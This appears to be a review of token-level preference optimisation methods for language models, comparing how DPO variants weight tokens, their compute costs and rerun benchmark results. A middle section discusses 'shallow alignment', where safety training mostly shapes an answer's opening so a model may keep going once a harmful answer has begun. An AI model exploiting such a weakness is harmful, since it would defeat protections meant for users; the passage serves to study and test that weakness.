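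Training the chat model with DPO on the first half of each response worked as well as training on the whole response. Training on only the first quarter did not raise its win rate above the 21.5 percent it had before DPO. The signal is concentrated towards the front of the response, but not in the first few words. Training on the second half, or on a random half, would show how much more useful the beginning is than the rest.

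The safety results depend on the data. With Skywork, keeping only a quarter of each response lowered the reward model's safety accuracy by only two points, although its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81 to 60 percent. One likely reason for the small drop in safety accuracy is that the first sentence of an answer to a harmful request often reveals whether the model will help. With UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, the same cut lowered safety accuracy by more than six points. These figures measure how well a reward model judges responses, not how a trained chat model behaves.

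In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reduce the weights gradually. Their method, D²PO, multiplies each token's term in the DPO loss by γ^*t*, where *t* is the token's position and γ is slightly below one. With γ = 0.98, the weight falls by half after about 34 positions and by 98 percent after 200. Because the weight depends only on position, the terms for an opening shared by both responses still cancel.

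Shao and colleagues report gains over DPO of 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard when the model was trained on its own responses. Tests of knowledge and mathematics showed no loss of general ability. Some of the improvement may come from controlling length. With γ = 0.98, the token weights add up to 49.1 for a 200-token answer and 49.9 for a 300-token one, which removes most of the longer answer's advantage in the loss. SamPO also improved on DPO by equalising length, without favouring early tokens.

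Both groups found that DPO changes a model's predictions most at the start of a response. They measured the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point at each position, and it was high at first and then fell. This fits the idea that token scores reflect changes in the expected outcome, since early choices determine much of what follows. There may also be a simpler cause, since Shao and colleagues found that later tokens had much higher probabilities, around 0.9 in some places, and such tokens have small gradients.

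Qi and colleagues then used a DPO-trained model to write the first part of each answer and its reference model to write the rest. For a given KL divergence, these answers received a higher reward than answers written by blending the two models' predictions throughout. ConfPO also produced better quality for the same divergence in its over-optimization test, but Qi and colleagues got their improvement without selective training. The reference model could apparently continue an answer well enough if the opening was good.

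### The risk for safety training

In an ordinary conversation, the model builds on a good opening to its answer, but safety training also has to work when the opening is bad. If training mainly changes how an answer begins, the protection depends on that beginning, because training may have barely changed how the model continues an answer that has already started unsafely.

Qi and colleagues see this danger in their own results. They warn that training on truncated data produces shallow alignment, which improves benchmark scores but may move models further from human values. They note that earlier work raised a related problem for safety training.

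Selective training could make the problem worse by weakening the training signal from later tokens in rejected responses. Suppose a rejected response starts to help with a harmful request and continues for 300 tokens. All-token DPO lowers the probability of each later step given that bad start, which may be the only training the model gets on what not to do at that point. Truncation removes this signal from the second half of the response, and D²PO reduces it to almost nothing after a few hundred tokens.

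Scores from a DPO-trained model could have the same effect without any rule about position. If the first sentence shows that the answer will be harmful, the expected reward has already dropped, so later tokens may score close to zero and SePO would tend to skip them.

The signal that these methods drop is already limited, because DPO makes one harmful continuation less likely without teaching the model to stop and return to a safe answer. To teach that, developers would need chosen responses that start badly and then recover, and a selection rule that keeps the tokens where the recovery happens.

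Some methods don't favour the beginning of a response. ConfPO selected tokens almost evenly throughout the responses, and TD-DPO gives extra weight to differences wherever they occur. TIS-DPO tended to give later tokens more weight, but its safety results came from ordinary harmful requests, which test whether a model begins its answer safely.

AlpacaEval and RewardBench's safety questions can't detect the weakness either, because neither makes the trained model continue from a bad start. A direct test would train copies of one model with different selection rules, then measure how often each copy recovers from a bad start and how often it refuses harmless requests.

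## Cost, and results when the methods are trained alike

Leaving tokens out of the loss saves little computation. The forward pass, which computes the probabilities, must still cover the whole text because later tokens depend on earlier ones. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, is hardly any shorter, because the gradient from a kept token runs back through the attention layers into earlier positions, including those of dropped tokens.

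The main part a developer can skip is the output layer, which turns the model's representation of a position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, this layer has about 0.5 billion of the 8 billion parameters, so skipping it for 70 percent of the tokens saves roughly 5 percent of the computation. SePO could save this computation because it chooses its tokens in advance. ConfPO needs every token's probability to choose tokens, so it can skip the layer only in the backward pass.

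Cutting off the end of each response, as Qi and colleagues did, does save computation. No later token depends on the missing text, so the model doesn't have to process it. Training on half of each response roughly halves the computation for the responses.

### What each method adds

As a rough estimate, suppose a forward pass through the policy takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two. A DPO step then takes four units, three for the policy and one for the forward pass through the reference model. A SimPO, SePO or ConfPO step takes three, because their losses don't use a reference model. This reduction of a quarter comes from leaving out the reference model, not from selecting tokens. It shrinks over repeated DPO runs if the developer stores the reference model's probabilities.

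The table applies this count to one complete training run, including preparation. The GAW-PO total instead comes from reported GPU hours.

| Method | Extra models | Extra work on the data | Reusable in later runs | Total cost (DPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | None | None | No | 0.75 |
| SePO, 13B policy | 1.1B oracle and its reference copy | Training the oracle and scoring every response | Yes | 0.9 |
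| SePO, 7B policy | 1.1B oracle and its reference copy | Training the oracle and scoring every response | Yes | 1.0 |
| ADPO | None | Counting tokens in 4,000 pairs | Yes | 1.0 |
| Se-DPO | Tiny weighting network | None | No | 1.0 |
| SparsePO | Small mask network | None | No | 1.0 |
| AttentionPO | None | Two forward passes per pair | Yes | 1.5 |
| GAW-PO | None | One gradient pass and two directional passes per pair | Yes | 2.6 |
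| TIS-DPO with DPO models | Two models the size of the policy | Two DPO runs and scoring every response | Yes | 3.5 |

Yang and colleagues claim that SePO cuts GPU training hours by up to 60 percent. Their abstract doesn't identify the baseline or specify whether the hours include the oracle. Training on 30 percent of the tokens can't by itself explain a saving that large. With a 13-billion-parameter policy, DPO takes 52 units by this count (4 × 13) and SePO's policy takes 39 (3 × 13). The oracle adds 6.6 units (four per billion parameters for DPO training and two for scoring), so the total saving is about 12 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the saving is close to zero.

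The saving approaches 25 percent if one oracle serves many policies. GPU hours could fall further if the memory freed by removing the reference model allows larger batches, or if the baseline is slower than DPO. SePO should normally use more compute than SimPO, which has no reference model either, because SePO also trains and runs an oracle.

TIS-DPO uses the most compute of any method in the table. A developer who already has a DPO-trained model needs only one more contrasting model, which lowers the total to about 2.5. The version that uses prompts lowers it to about 1.5, but GPT-4 did not rate its answers above DPO's in the TIS-DPO paper's main LLaMA2 test.

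Huang and colleagues describe AttentionPO as efficient because it adds only two forward passes per example. Each pass covers both responses, so the two together take about half as much compute as a DPO step on the same pair. The token weights come from the starting model and don't change, so a developer can store them.

Dutulescu and colleagues report that scoring for GAW-PO took about 63 GPU hours on H200 chips, compared with about 40 for a training run. Storing a separate gradient for each token of a 300-token response, over the probe's 160 million parameters, would take about 96 gigabytes at two bytes per number. To avoid this, the researchers fix one direction in parameter space and compute how fast each token's log-probability changes along it. That rate equals the inner product of the token's gradient with the direction, so a single pass scores the whole response.

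Computing the scores adds a lot to the GPU time of a single run, but proportionally much less to that of a search over settings. Seven runs take about 280 GPU hours without the scores and 343 with them.

### Reruns on the chat benchmarks

Researchers often compare their method with others by training them all on the same data. Saini and colleagues compared ADPO with DPO and five other methods this way. They tried three values of β for every method except SimPO, for which they searched a higher range.

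| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard (%) | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 47.8 | 51.6 | 48.5 | 32.8 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 52.1 | 50.4 | 34.9 |
| TDPO | 49.9 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| SePO | 50.6 | 52.3 | 50.7 | 35.1 |
| SparsePO | 51.1 | 52.6 | 51.4 | 35.4 |
| TGDPO | 51.4 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 35.2 |
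| ADPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 36.5 |

On AlpacaEval, SePO beat DPO by 0.88 points with Qwen and 0.27 with Llama. SparsePO beat DPO by 1.38 and 0.97 points, and TGDPO beat it by 1.68 and 1.57. Each win rate has a stated uncertainty of about 0.7 points. If these are standard errors, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about one point, and neither SePO lead is distinguishable from chance. On Arena-Hard, none of the three methods beat DPO by more than 0.7 points.

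TGDPO also had higher AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates than DPO in all four settings that Zhao and colleagues tested in the Se-DPO experiments. The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by about two points in three settings and by 6.2 in the fourth, which used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The Arena-Hard gains were between 2.2 and 4.3 points. Two separate teams, neither of which invented TGDPO, have therefore found that it improves on DPO, and this is better evidence than a larger gain reported only by a method's inventor. But TGDPO needs a model that has already finished training, so it also takes more computation than DPO.

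Huang and colleagues compared AttentionPO with three other token-level methods. The averages below are for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Training | Base, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Base, Arena-Hard (%) | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Instruct, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 9.7 | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| TI-DPO | 8.3 | 9.8 | 35.0 | 37.5 |
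| TDPO | 10.7 | 13.2 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| DPO | 21.9 | 38.3 | 49.0 | 55.3 |
| OTPO | 22.4 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

OTPO beat DPO in three of the four columns, but on Arena-Hard it led by seven points with the Base model and trailed by three with the Instruct model. TI-DPO and TDPO barely improved on the starting models, which looks more like failed training than a fair measure of either method. TDPO only adds a divergence term to DPO, and in the ADPO experiments it nearly tied with DPO on the same Instruct model.

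Huang and colleagues tried to make both TDPO and TI-DPO work. TI-DPO's published code stores the policy and the reference model at different numerical precisions, which performed much worse than the setting they finally chose. They also tried three learning rates and two values of β for TI-DPO, and two values of β for TDPO. Reading the answers, they found more invented content in TDPO's mathematics and coding answers than in DPO's, and TI-DPO's answers were less complete. They don't know what caused these problems.

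### Reruns on mathematics, reasoning and code

The GAW-PO experiments test token weighting on tasks that mostly have checkable answers. The starting Olmo 3 model averaged 39.86 percent on the eleven benchmarks. DPO raised this to 41.02, TIS-DPO to 41.34, TI-DPO to 40.91 and AAO to 40.52.

The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.2 points for the difference between two of these averages. TIS-DPO's lead of 0.32 points over DPO is therefore weak evidence that it is better, although it scored higher on nine of the eleven benchmarks. TI-DPO was level with DPO. AAO scored half a point lower than DPO, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

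However, the experiment could hardly have shown large differences, because DPO itself improved the model by only 1.16 points at β = 0.1. When training has so little effect, good token weights can't change the result much. The methods might have ranked differently if each had been trained at its best β.

### Reported gains and rerun gains

The table compares the gains over DPO that each method's inventors reported with those that other teams measured. Gains are in percentage points, and only SePO's two figures use the same measure.

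| Method | Gain in the inventors' tests | Gain in another team's tests |
|---|---|---|
| SePO | 1.4 to 6.6 on length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.9 and 0.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval |
| SparsePO | 0.9 on average over knowledge, reasoning and instruction tests | 1.4 and 1.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval |
| TIS-DPO | 22.3 in the share of safe answers | 0.3 on average over eleven benchmarks |
| AAO | 2.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 13.1 on Arena-Hard | −0.5 on average over eleven benchmarks |
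| ConfPO | 10.8 and 2.9 on length-controlled AlpacaEval | −16.5 in the share of non-sycophantic answers |

SePO's drop is the most informative. Its largest gain in the original experiments was on LLaMA2-Chat 7B, where DPO's win rate was only 7.8 percent, while DPO reached about 50 percent on both models in the ADPO tests. A weak baseline is easier to beat by a wide margin. The training pairs also differed, since Saini and colleagues used the policy's own answers and the original experiments used answers written by other models.

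TIS-DPO's two results hardly conflict, because a method can make a model much safer without making it better at mathematics. ConfPO's poor result was on Lai and colleagues' therapy dialogues, where its β may have been unsuitable.

### Why the same method gives different results

Changing only the evaluation can shift scores by more than most of the gains in this field. Before any preference training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 36.9 percent of its Arena-Hard comparisons in Huang and colleagues' tests and 21.4 percent in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The model and its opponent were the same in both tests, so the judge most likely caused the difference. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, and only differences within one paper mean much.

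DPO baselines can differ between papers even when the training setups are similar. Saini et al. (ADPO) and Zhao et al. (Se-DPO) both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from ArmoRM. Saini et al. report a length-controlled win rate of 50.4 percent, and Zhao et al. report 38.2 percent. Se-DPO's best length-controlled win rate, 47.4 percent, is about nine points above its own DPO baseline but below the DPO baseline in the ADPO paper.

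How SimPO compares with DPO depends on who trained the models. SimPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard in every setting that Saini and Zhao and their colleagues tried, and below DPO on average in the GAW-PO tests. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, the models that SimPO's inventors trained and released beat DPO by eight points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. SimPO's published settings don't always transfer. Dutulescu and colleagues doubled the original learning rate because the model didn't learn at it.

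Researchers rarely tune all the methods they compare with equal effort. Saini and colleagues searched over β for the competing methods, but they also compared ADPO's frequency thresholds on AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks in the final comparison. Dutulescu and colleagues mostly kept the published settings of the competing methods. They gave GAW-PO a higher learning rate, but DPO, TIS-DPO and AAO all shared one rate, so the comparison among those three is unaffected.

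The reruns also change the methods. Dutulescu and colleagues normalised TIS-DPO's weights within each response. The original method tends to put extra weight on chosen responses, which may have produced part of its gain, and the normalisation removes this extra weight if it gives every response the same average weight. Dutulescu and colleagues also fixed two thresholds that AAO normally learns and left out one of TI-DPO's loss terms. For SePO, Saini and colleagues list the selection ratio and the learning rate but not the oracle, although a poor oracle can ruin the result. They also describe their TGDPO run as using a KL penalty at each token, which sounds more like TDPO.

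Few of the papers measure how much the results vary between training runs. Huang and colleagues report intervals that cover only repeated evaluations of the same trained models. Dutulescu and colleagues report three runs with different seeds, but don't make clear whether they repeated the training or only the evaluation.

None of these comparisons is neutral, because every team was also testing its own method. The results for rival methods are still useful, since the ADPO team, for example, had no obvious reason to favour DPO over SePO. But good settings for DPO are well known, while a method with an oracle, a mask or a clamp is easier to set up badly, especially for a team that didn't design it. The token-level methods therefore probably perform better than the reruns suggest and worse than their inventors reported. It seems reasonable to expect SePO, SparsePO and TGDPO to improve on well-tuned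 DPO by up to about two points on AlpacaEval.

A neutral team would have to give every method the same number of tuning runs, choose settings on data outside the final benchmarks, and repeat the training with several seeds. Testing eight methods, with six settings each and two more seeds for the best setting, would take 64 runs. At 40 GPU hours per run, that is 2,560 GPU hours, not counting the hours needed for any scoring models.
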